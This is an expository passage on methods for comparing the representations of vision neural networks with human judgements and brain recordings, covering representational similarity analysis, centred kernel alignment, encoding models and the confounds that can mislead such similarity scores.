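Reading studies compare how long people look at each word, recorded by an eye tracker, with the score that a gradient or an attention weight gives the same word in a language model. Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, found that fixation times for English sentences correlated strongly with gradient-based saliency but not with attention weights. Eberle, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, found that training a language model on a particular task did not bring its attention closer to that of people reading for the same task. People look longer at long and rare words whatever the sentence is about, much as they look towards the centre of an image, so a comparison should include a baseline that scores words only by length and frequency.

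## Comparing activation patterns across networks, brains and judgements

Even when a saliency map shows that a network relies on the same regions as people, the two may use different features within them. To find out what a network extracts from a picture, researchers look at the activations of its units, individually or a whole layer at a time.

### What a single unit responds to

A selectivity measure compares a unit's responses to one category with its responses to everything else. A simple form is

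selectivity = (*h* − *o*) / (*h* + *o*)

where *h* is the unit's mean activation for, say, horses and *o* is its mean activation for other pictures. With means of 3 and 1, the selectivity is 0.5. For a unit that never goes below zero, 1 means that it responds only to horses and 0 means that it has no preference. The result depends on the other pictures, though. If they all show cars, a unit that responds to any kind of fur will look like a horse unit.

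A researcher who doesn't know which category to test can run many pictures through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, did this for an eight-layer network that had learned to classify objects. Units in the early layers preferred striped edges or patches of colour, while units in deeper layers preferred complex forms that covered more of the picture. It can be unclear what the pictures have in common that activates the unit. If they all show horses on grass, it may respond to the horse, the grass or the combination.

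A program can also synthesise an image that maximises the unit's activation. It starts from noise, computes the gradient of the activation for every pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. To keep the image from turning into speckle, the program usually maximises

*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

Here *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for image *x*, *R*(*x*) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty makes the image easier to recognise, but some of what the image shows then comes from the penalty rather than the unit. Borowski and colleagues reported in 2021 that natural pictures help people understand a unit's activations better than synthesised ones do.

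### Can people tell what a feature stands for?

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand what six vision transformers have learned. Two had learned to classify labelled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with text.

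Single units are poorly suited to such a study because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each activation pattern as a combination of a few features from a long list. It used 38 of several thousand features to describe each image patch.

Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where the feature responded, and a synthesised image. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture, or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

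Colin and colleagues avoided the usual test, in which people choose which of two new pictures activates a unit, because people can pass it by elimination. They repeated that test with example pictures from the middle of the unit's activation range, which should barely help. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. An earlier study had found ResNet-50 easier to interpret, with 83% correct answers against 80% for the transformer. The order reverses when each score is compared with its baseline, since the transformer is about 26 points above its own and ResNet-50 is 23.

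On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100, the larger of the two classifiers scored 86. Among foundation models of about the same size, CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and DINOv2 and SigLIP about 71. The classifier also did better on the written descriptions. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they located them worst, so confidence is not good evidence of understanding a feature. The researchers selected features that mattered for classifying ImageNet pictures, which may favour networks trained to classify.

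Networks were easier to understand when their features responded to small parts of a picture (a correlation of 0.91). Some of this could come from the method, because the same heat maps were used to measure the spread of the responses and to set the correct answers for the clicks. But people's descriptions of such networks' features also agreed more closely, and that agreement was scored from the words alone.

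Whether a network relied on the same regions as people had almost no correlation with how well people understood its features (0.14). With six networks, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 to be significant, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate relation. On one of two datasets, how well people understood a network's features did correlate significantly (0.84) with its agreement with people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass.

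### Representational similarity analysis

Even a unit that people understand is hard to compare with another network or a brain, because it has no obvious counterpart in the other network and a brain scanner doesn't record single nerve cells. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing the distances between activation patterns instead of the patterns themselves. The method has four steps.

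1. Choose a set of pictures, and show the same ones to the network and to people.
2. Record the activation pattern of one layer for each picture. For people, record the response pattern of one brain region, or collect judgements of how similar the pictures are.
3. For the network and for people, compute how dissimilar each pair of pictures is. The resulting table is a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). With *n* pictures, it has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs.
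4. Correlate the two RDMs, counting each pair once.

Suppose the pictures show a cat, a dog, a car and a truck.

| Pair | People | Network | Rank, people | Rank, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat–car | 0.90 | 0.70 | 5 | 4 |
| Cat–truck | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog–car | 0.85 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
| Dog–truck | 0.95 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 |
| Car–truck | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 | 2 |

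The ranks differ by 1 for four of the pairs, so the squared differences add up to 4. For *m* = 6 pairs, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886

Most of this correlation comes from the distinction between animals and vehicles. A hypothetical network that made only that distinction, with a dissimilarity of 0 within each group and 1 between them, would score 0.83.

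The six values also aren't independent, because each picture appears in three pairs. A researcher can allow for this by shuffling the picture labels of one RDM and counting how often a random labelling gives a correlation at least as high. Four pictures have only 24 possible labellings, and here only the correct one reaches 0.886, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, which is the lowest possible with four pictures.

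### Brain recordings and similarity judgements

Cichy and colleagues used 118 pictures, which make 6,903 pairs. They recorded the brain activity of fifteen people viewing the pictures, using functional MRI to show where activity changed and magnetoencephalography to show when. The representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) of the network's early layers matched those of visual areas at the back of the brain, and the late layers' RDMs also matched those of areas further forward. Later layers tended to match the brain at later moments, although the correlation between layer and time was only 0.35.

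An untrained copy of the network also resembled the brain to some extent, and it resembled V1, the first visual area of the cortex, more closely than the trained copy did. Some of the resemblance therefore comes from the network's design alone, and a study needs to include an untrained network to measure how much.

The choice of layer can also determine which network looks more human-like. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, every convolutional network matched people's behaviour best in its final layer, whereas vision transformers trained on pictures with text did so in their middle layers. Comparing only final layers would have put those transformers at a disadvantage.

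Similarity judgements are cheaper to collect than brain recordings, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of pictures. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used 360 pictures of rocks, which make 64,620 pairs, and most pairs had only one or two human ratings. In an odd-one-out task, people instead see three pictures and pick the one that doesn't belong, which marks the other two as similar. Researchers can also use these choices to find underlying dimensions, as in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025).

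Sanders and colleagues argue that correlating whole RDMs can understate how much two systems share. Suppose two observers judge rocks by lightness and shininess, but one relies mostly on lightness and the other on shininess. Their RDMs may correlate weakly even though they use the same dimensions.

The researchers asked vision-language models to rate the pairs and turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map of the rocks. They rotated and stretched this map to fit the human one, then correlated the two maps one dimension at a time. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for red–green hue. When they gave the model's map ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so GPT-4o's ratings did reflect hue, but the smaller map had captured it poorly. These results concern the models' stated judgements, which may differ from what an RDM of their activations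 would show.

### Choosing a distance

Dissimilarity can mean several things. Suppose a layer has three units, with the pattern (1, 2, 3) for a cat, (2, 4, 6) for a dog and (3, 2, 1) for a car.

| Distance between patterns *a* and *b* | Calculation | Cat–dog | Cat–car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √Σ(*a* − *b*)² | 3.74 | 2.83 |
| Cosine | 1 − Σ*ab*/√(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²) | 0 | 0.29 |
| Correlation | 1 − Pearson correlation of *a* and *b* | 0 | 2 |

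The cat is closer to the car than to the dog by Euclidean distance, but identical to the dog by cosine and correlation distance, because the dog's pattern is the cat's pattern doubled. Cosine distance ignores a pattern's overall strength, and correlation distance also ignores its average level. Whether that is desirable depends on whether a stronger response means anything in the system under study.

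Brain recordings need further care because noise inflates distances. Even if a region responds identically to two pictures, the recorded patterns will differ a little, and an ordinary distance can't go below zero to compensate. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, therefore use a cross-validated distance, which combines two independent recordings of each picture:

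*d* = Σ(*a*₁ − *b*₁)(*a*₂ − *b*₂)

Suppose the true difference at one place in the brain is zero, but noise makes the recorded difference 0.5 the first time and −0.3 the second. Squaring either one gives a positive number, 0.25 or 0.09. Multiplying the two differences gives −0.15, and over many pairs of recordings, such products average out to zero because the noise in one recording is unrelated to the noise in the other.

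Schütt and colleagues use a version that also adjusts for the noise in each channel (one recorded place or cell). Scaling each channel by its own noise improved the comparison of models. Adjusting for noise that channels share sometimes improved it a little more and never made it worse.

RSA studies usually call the human ceiling a noise ceiling and give it as a range. The lower end is the average correlation between each person's RDM and the mean RDM of the other people. For the upper end, the mean also includes that person's RDM, which makes the correlation slightly too high.

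### New people and new pictures

If one network predicts people's RDMs better than another, the difference may hold only for the pictures in the experiment. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 stimuli, and drew a small sample of those stimuli for each experiment. With 40 people, statistical tests that allowed only for differences between people wrongly favored one model in 60% of experiments, when the error rate should have been 5%. Testing more people raised the error rate, because it made the tests more sensitive to differences that came only from the choice of stimuli.

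The remedy is a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much a result would vary if somebody repeated the experiment. To generalise to new people and new pictures, the researcher has to resample both. The simple way of doing this counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose the true variance is 1 from people, 2 from pictures and 1 from noise, a total of 4. Resampling only people gives 1 + 1 = 2, resampling only pictures gives 2 + 1 = 3, and resampling both gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The corrected estimate is

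2 × (people only + pictures only) − both = 2 × (2 + 3) − 6 = 4

In their simulations, this was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli. Many published comparisons use enough people but don't account for how the results might change with different pictures.

A significant correlation between two RDMs is easy to obtain. Pictures that are physically very similar tend to produce similar patterns in any visual system, so even very different systems usually have positively correlated RDMs. Because a correlation above zero is therefore little evidence for a particular model, Schütt and colleagues recommend comparing the model with other models and with the noise ceiling.

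### Encoding models and centred kernel alignment

An encoding model predicts people's responses themselves. For each place in the brain, a regression gives every unit in a layer a weight:

predicted response = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

The researcher fits the weights on some pictures and tests the predictions on others. If the layer has 4,096 units and the experiment uses only 1,000 pictures, infinitely many sets of weights can fit equally well, so the regression needs an extra rule, such as a preference for small weights. Schütt and colleagues point out that the score then depends on both the network and the rule, which makes it harder to interpret.

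Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no fitting. The program first subtracts each unit's average over all pictures. For every pair of pictures, it then multiplies the two patterns unit by unit and adds up the products. This gives one table of similarities for the network, *K*, and another for the brain region, *L*:

CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if the features behind them are uncorrelated.

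These measures can disagree completely. For example, a brain region might have a single response, which is 1 for the cat and the dog and 0 for the car and the truck. A network might have one unit that responds in the same way, and a second unit whose response is 10 for the pictures taken indoors (the cat and the car) and 0 for the others.

| Measure | Original units | Units rescaled to vary equally |
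|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Pearson correlation) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| CKA | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Encoding model | Can predict perfectly | Can predict perfectly |

The encoding model succeeds by giving the indoor unit a weight of zero. Its fit is unaffected by features that the network represents but the brain region doesn't, or by how strongly the network represents each feature. RSA and CKA are affected by the indoor unit, which dominates both in the original network. Neither depends on which units carry the information, so a network that spread the same two features over a hundred units without changing the distances would get the same scores. None of the three measures shows whether the network uses a feature for its answer.

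An encoding model is suited to testing whether a network contains the features needed to predict a brain region's responses. RSA and CKA are better for testing the stronger claim that the network and the region give those features similar weight. Rescaling the units changed RSA from −0.5 to 0.5 in this example, so studies have to report preprocessing steps like this.

### Nine designs with nearly the same score

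In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) tested how much a network's design matters. They compared nine convolutional networks with between 8 and 201 layers, all trained on ImageNet. The human data came from 24 people who were scanned while viewing 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The researchers computed RDMs for each person's inferior temporal cortex, the human counterpart of the monkey region mentioned earlier.

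They then fitted each network to the human data. They reduced every layer to the 100 dimensions along which its responses to 3,020 other pictures varied most, computed an RDM for each dimension, and weighted these RDMs to match the human RDMs as closely as possible. They combined the layers in the same way. They computed all scores on people and pictures left out of the fitting.

| Network | Share of explainable variance |
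|---|---|
| Untrained, layers not fitted | 12% |
| Trained, layers not fitted | 19% or 21% (the paper gives both) |
| Untrained, layers fitted | 21% |
| Trained, layers fitted | 48% |

Explainable variance is the squared correlation divided by the squared noise ceiling. Even the networks that were not fitted within layers had a weight for each whole layer. Training and fitting together helped much more than either alone. Storrs and colleagues take this to mean ImageNet training produces useful features, but not in the proportions found in the brain.

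After training and fitting, the networks differed from one another no more than people did. Neither depth nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted a network's score. The scores of three of the nine networks did not differ significantly from the lower end of the noise ceiling.

A high score on this test is therefore not enough to choose one design over another. Networks much shallower than the 201-layer DenseNet did about as well, but someone who had tested only DenseNet might have concluded that the brain needs great depth. The fitting partly explains why the scores were so similar. Before it, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than people did, and the fitted weights removed most of those differences. The data, which came from 62 pictures and a noisy scanner, may also be too coarse to show real differences between networks.

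The fitted networks also predicted V1 well, although its RDMs are quite different from those of inferior temporal cortex. A person's own inferior temporal RDM correlated at 0.383 with the average inferior temporal RDM, while a person's V1 RDM correlated with it at only 0.163. For V1, the weights shifted towards earlier layers. Fitting can combine a network's many features into a reasonable match to either region, so a good score for inferior temporal cortex doesn't mean that the network resembles that region in particular.

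The nine networks may also have learned much the same thing. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that networks with different designs, tasks and training pictures share a set of dimensions. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If most of the similarity score comes from dimensions that nearly every network learns, the score is little help in identifying what is special to one of them.

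Storrs and colleagues conclude that what the networks have in common matters more than how they differ. All nine are deep, pass information in one direction, and apply filters that each cover a limited area. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the study included no network without these properties, so it can't show which of them are necessary. The scores do support choosing a trained network over an untrained one. To choose between trained networks, researchers need pictures on which the networks make different predictions.

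### Retraining networks on people's similarity judgements

Researchers can train networks to produce human-like activation patterns, just as the neural harmonizer trained them to produce human-like saliency maps. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this with odd-one-out choices in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Networks and people often disagree about which item is the odd one out. Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

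The human data came from THINGS, a collection with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. But it covers only 1,854 pictures, and Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful networks trained directly on so few pictures quickly overfit and lose earlier skills. The researchers therefore worked in three steps.

The researchers first made a teacher model from SigLIP-SO400M, a large network trained on pictures with text. They kept its weights fixed and learned a linear adjustment of its activation patterns that best reproduced people's odd-one-out choices. Softmax turns the adjusted similarities within a triplet into the probability that each pair belongs together. If the similarity is 2 for a cat and a dog and 0 for either animal and a truck, the probability for the cat and the dog is exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(0)) = 0.79, which is also the probability that the truck is the odd one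 out. The training used estimates of how divided people were over each triplet, so the teacher learned to give more even probabilities where people disagreed more. It matched people's choices 61.7% of the time, close to the human ceiling of 66.67%.

In the second step, the teacher labelled about ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures, too many for people to label at reasonable cost. Most triplets contained two pictures from one cluster of similar images and one from another. Finally, the researchers trained several other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, so the students never learned directly from human choices.

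Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new human choices at three levels to test the students. Coarse triplets showed three broadly different kinds of thing, fine triplets three things from one category, and class-boundary triplets two things from one category and one from another. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Level | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement between people |
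|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–58%, with one network at 63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The students could exceed the human figure on coarse triplets because the majority's choice counted as the correct answer. A network can exceed a pairwise ceiling for saliency maps in much the same way.

Muttenthaler and colleagues expected the large gain on coarse triplets. In their preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), they call the gain on fine triplets surprising, because THINGS mostly reflects coarse distinctions and neither the teacher nor the students had learned fine ones from people.

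The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On coarse triplets, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. The training did not use response times, so this rise is better evidence than the choices that the students had learned something general about people's judgements.

The students' activation patterns also resembled one another much more closely after retraining. An ordinary vision transformer had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after retraining it placed them close to other animals. This convergence is weak evidence that networks naturally arrive at a human-like organisation, because all the students had learned from the same teacher.

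The students also improved at other tasks. Their accuracy at classifying images from a single labelled example of each category rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The training didn't reward classification directly, so the new activation patterns were useful for more than odd-one-out choices. But some of the benefit could have come from the teacher, a large network that had already learned a great deal about pictures, rather than from people. A fair control is a student that learns from the same teacher without the human adjustment.

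## When similar activation patterns mislead

In the earlier example of representational similarity analysis (RSA), a network that only distinguished animals from vehicles scored 0.83 against people's judgements of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck. Suppose the cat and the dog stand on grass, and the car and the truck on roads. A network that responds only to the background gives both animals one pattern and both vehicles another. Its table of dissimilarities (RDM) is the same as the first network's, so it also scores 0.83, although it does not respond to the animals or vehicles.

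If the dog is now on a road and the car is on grass, people's judgements should hardly change. The background network works exactly as before, but it gives the cat and the car the same pattern, and its score falls to −0.83.

The original score of 0.83 was calculated correctly. As Schütt and colleagues explain, an RDM captures the information that any linear decoder, meaning anything that computes a weighted sum of the activations, could extract. For the original four pictures, a decoder could separate animals from vehicles using either network, but this does not show that both networks separate them by the same features.

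### Mimic and modulation effects

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) simulated two problems. In a mimic effect, two systems that work differently get a high similarity score because of the stimuli. In a modulation effect, the score for the same two systems changes with the stimuli.

The simplest simulation uses no neural network. Its stimuli are 100 points on a plane, grouped into two clusters. One system bases the similarity of two points on the straight-line distance between them, and the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin.

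| Cluster centres | Distance between centres | Angle between centres |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 76° |
| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 0° |

Both systems separate the clusters in the top row, and their similarity tables correlate strongly. The system that uses angles can't separate the clusters in the bottom row, and the correlation is low, even though neither system's rule has changed.

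Dujmović and colleagues then trained a deep network, VGG-16, to sort photographs into ten categories, and computed the dissimilarities between categories in its last convolutional layer. They added a single pixel to every picture, in a place that depended on the category. A program chose the ten places so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the network's dissimilarities. If the network had similar patterns for cats and dogs, for example, their pixels would tend to be close together. A second network trained on these altered pictures classified them perfectly, but was near chance without the pixel.

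When the test pictures contained the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower for networks trained with pixels whose positions were unrelated or inversely related to the original dissimilarities. Without the pixels, all the scores were low.

Putting the pixels in other places lowered the score, which shouldn't have happened if the pixel network had kept ordinary visual features and used the pixel only in its final step. That was a reasonable worry, because the network's training started from weights learned on ImageNet. In later simulations, the researchers also used random starting weights to train the networks that relied on the added mark.

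One of these simulations used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories. The added mark was a 5-by-5-pixel white patch, which the monkeys had never seen. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' RDM as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures. Averaging within categories left only 28 distances to match, but the researchers report similar results with all 3,200 pictures separate.

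In their earlier simulations, the researchers had fitted the pixels' positions to the system they wanted to imitate, which nobody does with ordinary photographs. In the last one, they placed the pixels without using the brain data. The pictures came from six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. Pixels for living things were closer to one another than to those for objects, and pixels for faces were close together. Over five such arrangements, the networks matched human brain responses to 92 pictures as well as a normally trained network did. The match was significantly worse when the pixels were placed at random.

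This simulation is the most important because many natural features follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs resemble each other in colour, texture and shape more than either resembles an aeroplane, so a network that used only one of these features could produce a human-like RDM. However, a planted pixel identifies the category perfectly, which texture rarely does. The simulations also don't measure how much of any published score comes from a confound. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still call the mistaken inference "probable", which goes further than their evidence.

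Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, found a related problem in real data from Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain responses and behaviour. For one set of recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex, a good part of the prediction score came from the pictures' backgrounds rather than the objects. The monkeys' cells may well respond to backgrounds too, so the predictions can be accurate, but that part of the score is not evidence that the network recognises objects as monkeys do.

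Some researchers would reply that a system's representation is its pattern of similarities, so two systems with the same RDM represent the pictures alike by definition, and the mimic effect is no mistake. But the modulation effect remains under this definition, because the same two systems can represent one set of pictures alike and another set differently. The definition also doesn't help a researcher find out whether a network recognises a balloon by its shape or its shine.

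### Different RDMs for the same function

A low score can mislead too. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe two codes that carry the same information but have different RDMs. Imagine four units that respond to the direction of an arrow. Their preferred directions are 90° apart, and each unit's activation is

activation = max(0, cos(angle between the arrow and the preferred direction))

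If the preferred directions are up, right, down and left, an arrow pointing up gives the pattern (1, 0, 0, 0) and an arrow pointing right gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The cosine distance between them is 1. If all four preferred directions are turned by 45°, each arrow activates two units at 0.71, and one of those units responds to both arrows, so the distance falls to 0.5. A decoder whose weights turn by the same amount can still recover the exact direction of any arrow.

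An RDM based on such distances stays the same if all the activation patterns are rotated or reflected together. Turning the units' preferred directions, however, changes the distances, because each unit replaces negative values with zero, and after the turn different units are at zero for a given arrow. The distances change even though the turn makes no difference to a task that treats all directions alike.

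More units make the effect smaller. When the number of units *n* is a multiple of four and each responds to half of all directions, the similarity between two arrows 90° apart varies over a range of at most

(2/*n*) × tan(π/*n*)

This is 0.5 for 4 units, but only about 0.1 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. Having many units isn't a complete safeguard, because training can make them redundant. In one simulation, 15 units gradually lined up in four directions, and the similarities kept drifting as training continued.

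Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. They measured each network's offset, meaning how far its preferred angles had turned. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The quality of the reproductions was almost uncorrelated with the offset (0.03).

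The argument covers only tasks that treat all rotations alike, so applying it to object recognition requires more care. Photographs mostly show dogs upright, and a classifier can benefit from learning that. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that RDMs for rotated pictures also vary in standard vision networks, but don't claim that those variations are irrelevant to the networks' tasks.

### When the task leaves the representation free

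Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked more generally when the task determines an RDM. They analysed networks with one hidden layer and no step that sets negative values to zero:

output = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

*W*₁ turns the input *x* into hidden activations, and *W*₂ turns those activations into the output. Any invertible matrix *Q* can be slipped between them without changing the output:

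(*W*₂*Q*⁻¹)(*QW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The hidden activations do change, though. Suppose a layer's pattern is (0, 0) for a cat, (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 2) for a car, so the cat is closer to the dog than to the car. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 leaves every output the same, but the dog's pattern becomes (4, 0) and the cat is now closer to the car.

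The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel it. Braun and colleagues used this to arrange a layer's activation patterns in the shape of an elephant while the network still performed its task perfectly. They did something similar with a nonlinear network for handwritten digits, without changing its answers on the training set.

Extra constraints can remove this freedom. Suppose a unit has activation *h* and outgoing weight *w*, and somebody multiplies the activation by *a* and divides the weight by *a*. If training also keeps activations and outgoing weights small, it has to minimise

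*a*²*h*² + *w*²/*a*²

The sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, which fixes the size of *a*. In the full network, this kind of constraint allows only rotations and reflections, which don't affect the RDM, so the training data determine the RDM completely. Keeping both sets of weights small also gives a unique RDM, but not necessarily the same one. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore score below 1 if they were trained under different constraints.

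Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was a reliable guide to function in these networks only when constraints beyond the task forced a unique representational dissimilarity matrix. Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to noise in the weights provides such a constraint, because the damage from that noise grows with the size of the activations and the outgoing weights. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not provide it.

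Despite these results, trained networks and brains may both have RDMs that reflect their tasks, because ordinary training often favours small weights and brains have to work with noisy connections. But a similarity score can't show by itself that they learn in a way that produces such RDMs. In Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's simulations, even a penalty on activations left more than one possible RDM when the stimuli were symmetrical.

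### Strong features and selective units

A network can use two features equally well and still represent one far more strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one position, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other positions were 1. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

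The researchers then measured how much of the variation in a layer's activations each feature explained, and the easy feature explained far more. When they plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, they saw two clusters separated by the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone looking only at the plot would conclude that the network had learned a single simple feature.

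Part of the difference comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features that appeared in 10% of the training examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones that appeared in 50%, although the network's output was perfectly accurate for both.

The effect on RSA can be drastic. Imagine three networks that see four pictures, one for each combination of two features.

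| Network | Strength of easy feature | Strength of hard feature | RSA score with network A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −0.38 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.998 |

The scores use Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation. A decoder could read either of the two features from network A or B without error. Network C lacks the hard feature, yet it matches A almost perfectly on these scores.

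Networks don't always represent the easiest feature most strongly. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though it was the hardest of the three to learn. But when each picture had three objects and each question had only two possible answers, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction for easy features, and have to measure the bias in the network they are studying.

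A unit's selectivity is an equally poor guide to whether the network uses it. Braun and colleagues added units with outgoing weights of zero to a trained network. Such a unit could respond to every picture of a horse and nothing else, giving it a selectivity of 1, but removing it would not change any of the network's answers. The unit would still change the RDM by adding to the distances between pictures of horses and other pictures.

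Those units were artificial, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found something similar in trained image classifiers (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018). They switched off units and measured how much accuracy fell. A unit's selectivity for a category poorly predicted the loss. This doesn't make selective units useless, since another unit may take over, or the loss may fall on one category and hardly affect the average. To show that the network needs a "horse unit" to recognise horses, a researcher has to test how switching it off affects accuracy on horse pictures.

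### The dispute over prediction scores

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that vision researchers have read too much into scores for how accurately deep networks classify photographs and how well they predict people's errors and brain responses. Claims that these networks are the best models of human vision rest largely on such scores. The datasets behind these scores mostly consist of varied pictures in which researchers haven't changed one feature while holding the others constant, so they can't tell from a good prediction which feature produced it. Bowers and colleagues add that the same networks fail to reproduce most findings from psychological experiments that do control the features, and conclude that models should have to explain those findings first.

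The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from other researchers. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues object that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model, and that separate models for separate phenomena would fragment the field. They would rather add more comparisons with people to shared tests such as Brain-Score. Golan, Taylor and colleagues argue that deep networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the whole approach. They add that networks, unlike most psychological theories, make a prediction for any picture. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos reply that a model should both predict and explain, and that future networks may not share today's failures.

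Golan and colleagues are right that one network's failure doesn't rule out other designs. But that doesn't justify inferring a shared mechanism from good predictions, the inference Bowers and colleagues criticise. Adding controlled experiments to a shared test would help both sides, as long as researchers report each result separately. If they average the results instead, a good score on natural photographs can hide a complete failure on the experiment designed to identify the feature.

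Even with a very large dataset, the best predictor may be the wrong model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this by simulation. The study fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices, then used each model in turn to generate artificial choices and compared how well all 20 predicted them. The model that had generated the choices was the best predictor more often as the data increased, but still less than 80% of the time with millions of simulated choices.

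Picking at random would succeed 5% of the time, so the scores were informative. But one of the candidates in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* was always the true source of the data, and there may be no such candidate in a comparison with real people.

### Controls for a similarity score

The most useful control is a set of stimuli for which rival explanations predict different RDMs. In the example with animals and vehicles, researchers would show each object on both grass and roads. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues call for this kind of image manipulation whenever researchers use RSA to compare networks with people (*Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, 2024). When the rivals are two networks, a program can search for "controversial stimuli", pictures for which the networks make contrasting predictions.

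Researchers can also write down an RDM for each hypothesis. An RDM for backgrounds would have 0 for two pictures with the same kind of background and 1 for two with different kinds. If this RDM matches the human data as well as the network does, the network's score is no evidence that the network recognises the objects.

With existing data, researchers can try to remove the similarity that comes from the inputs. The partial correlation used earlier for centre bias works here too. In the previous section, the network's RDM for the four pictures correlated at 0.886 with people's. With the animals on grass and the vehicles on roads, each of these RDMs correlates at 0.828 with the background RDM, so the corrected score is

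(0.886 − 0.828²) / (1 − 0.828²) = 0.64
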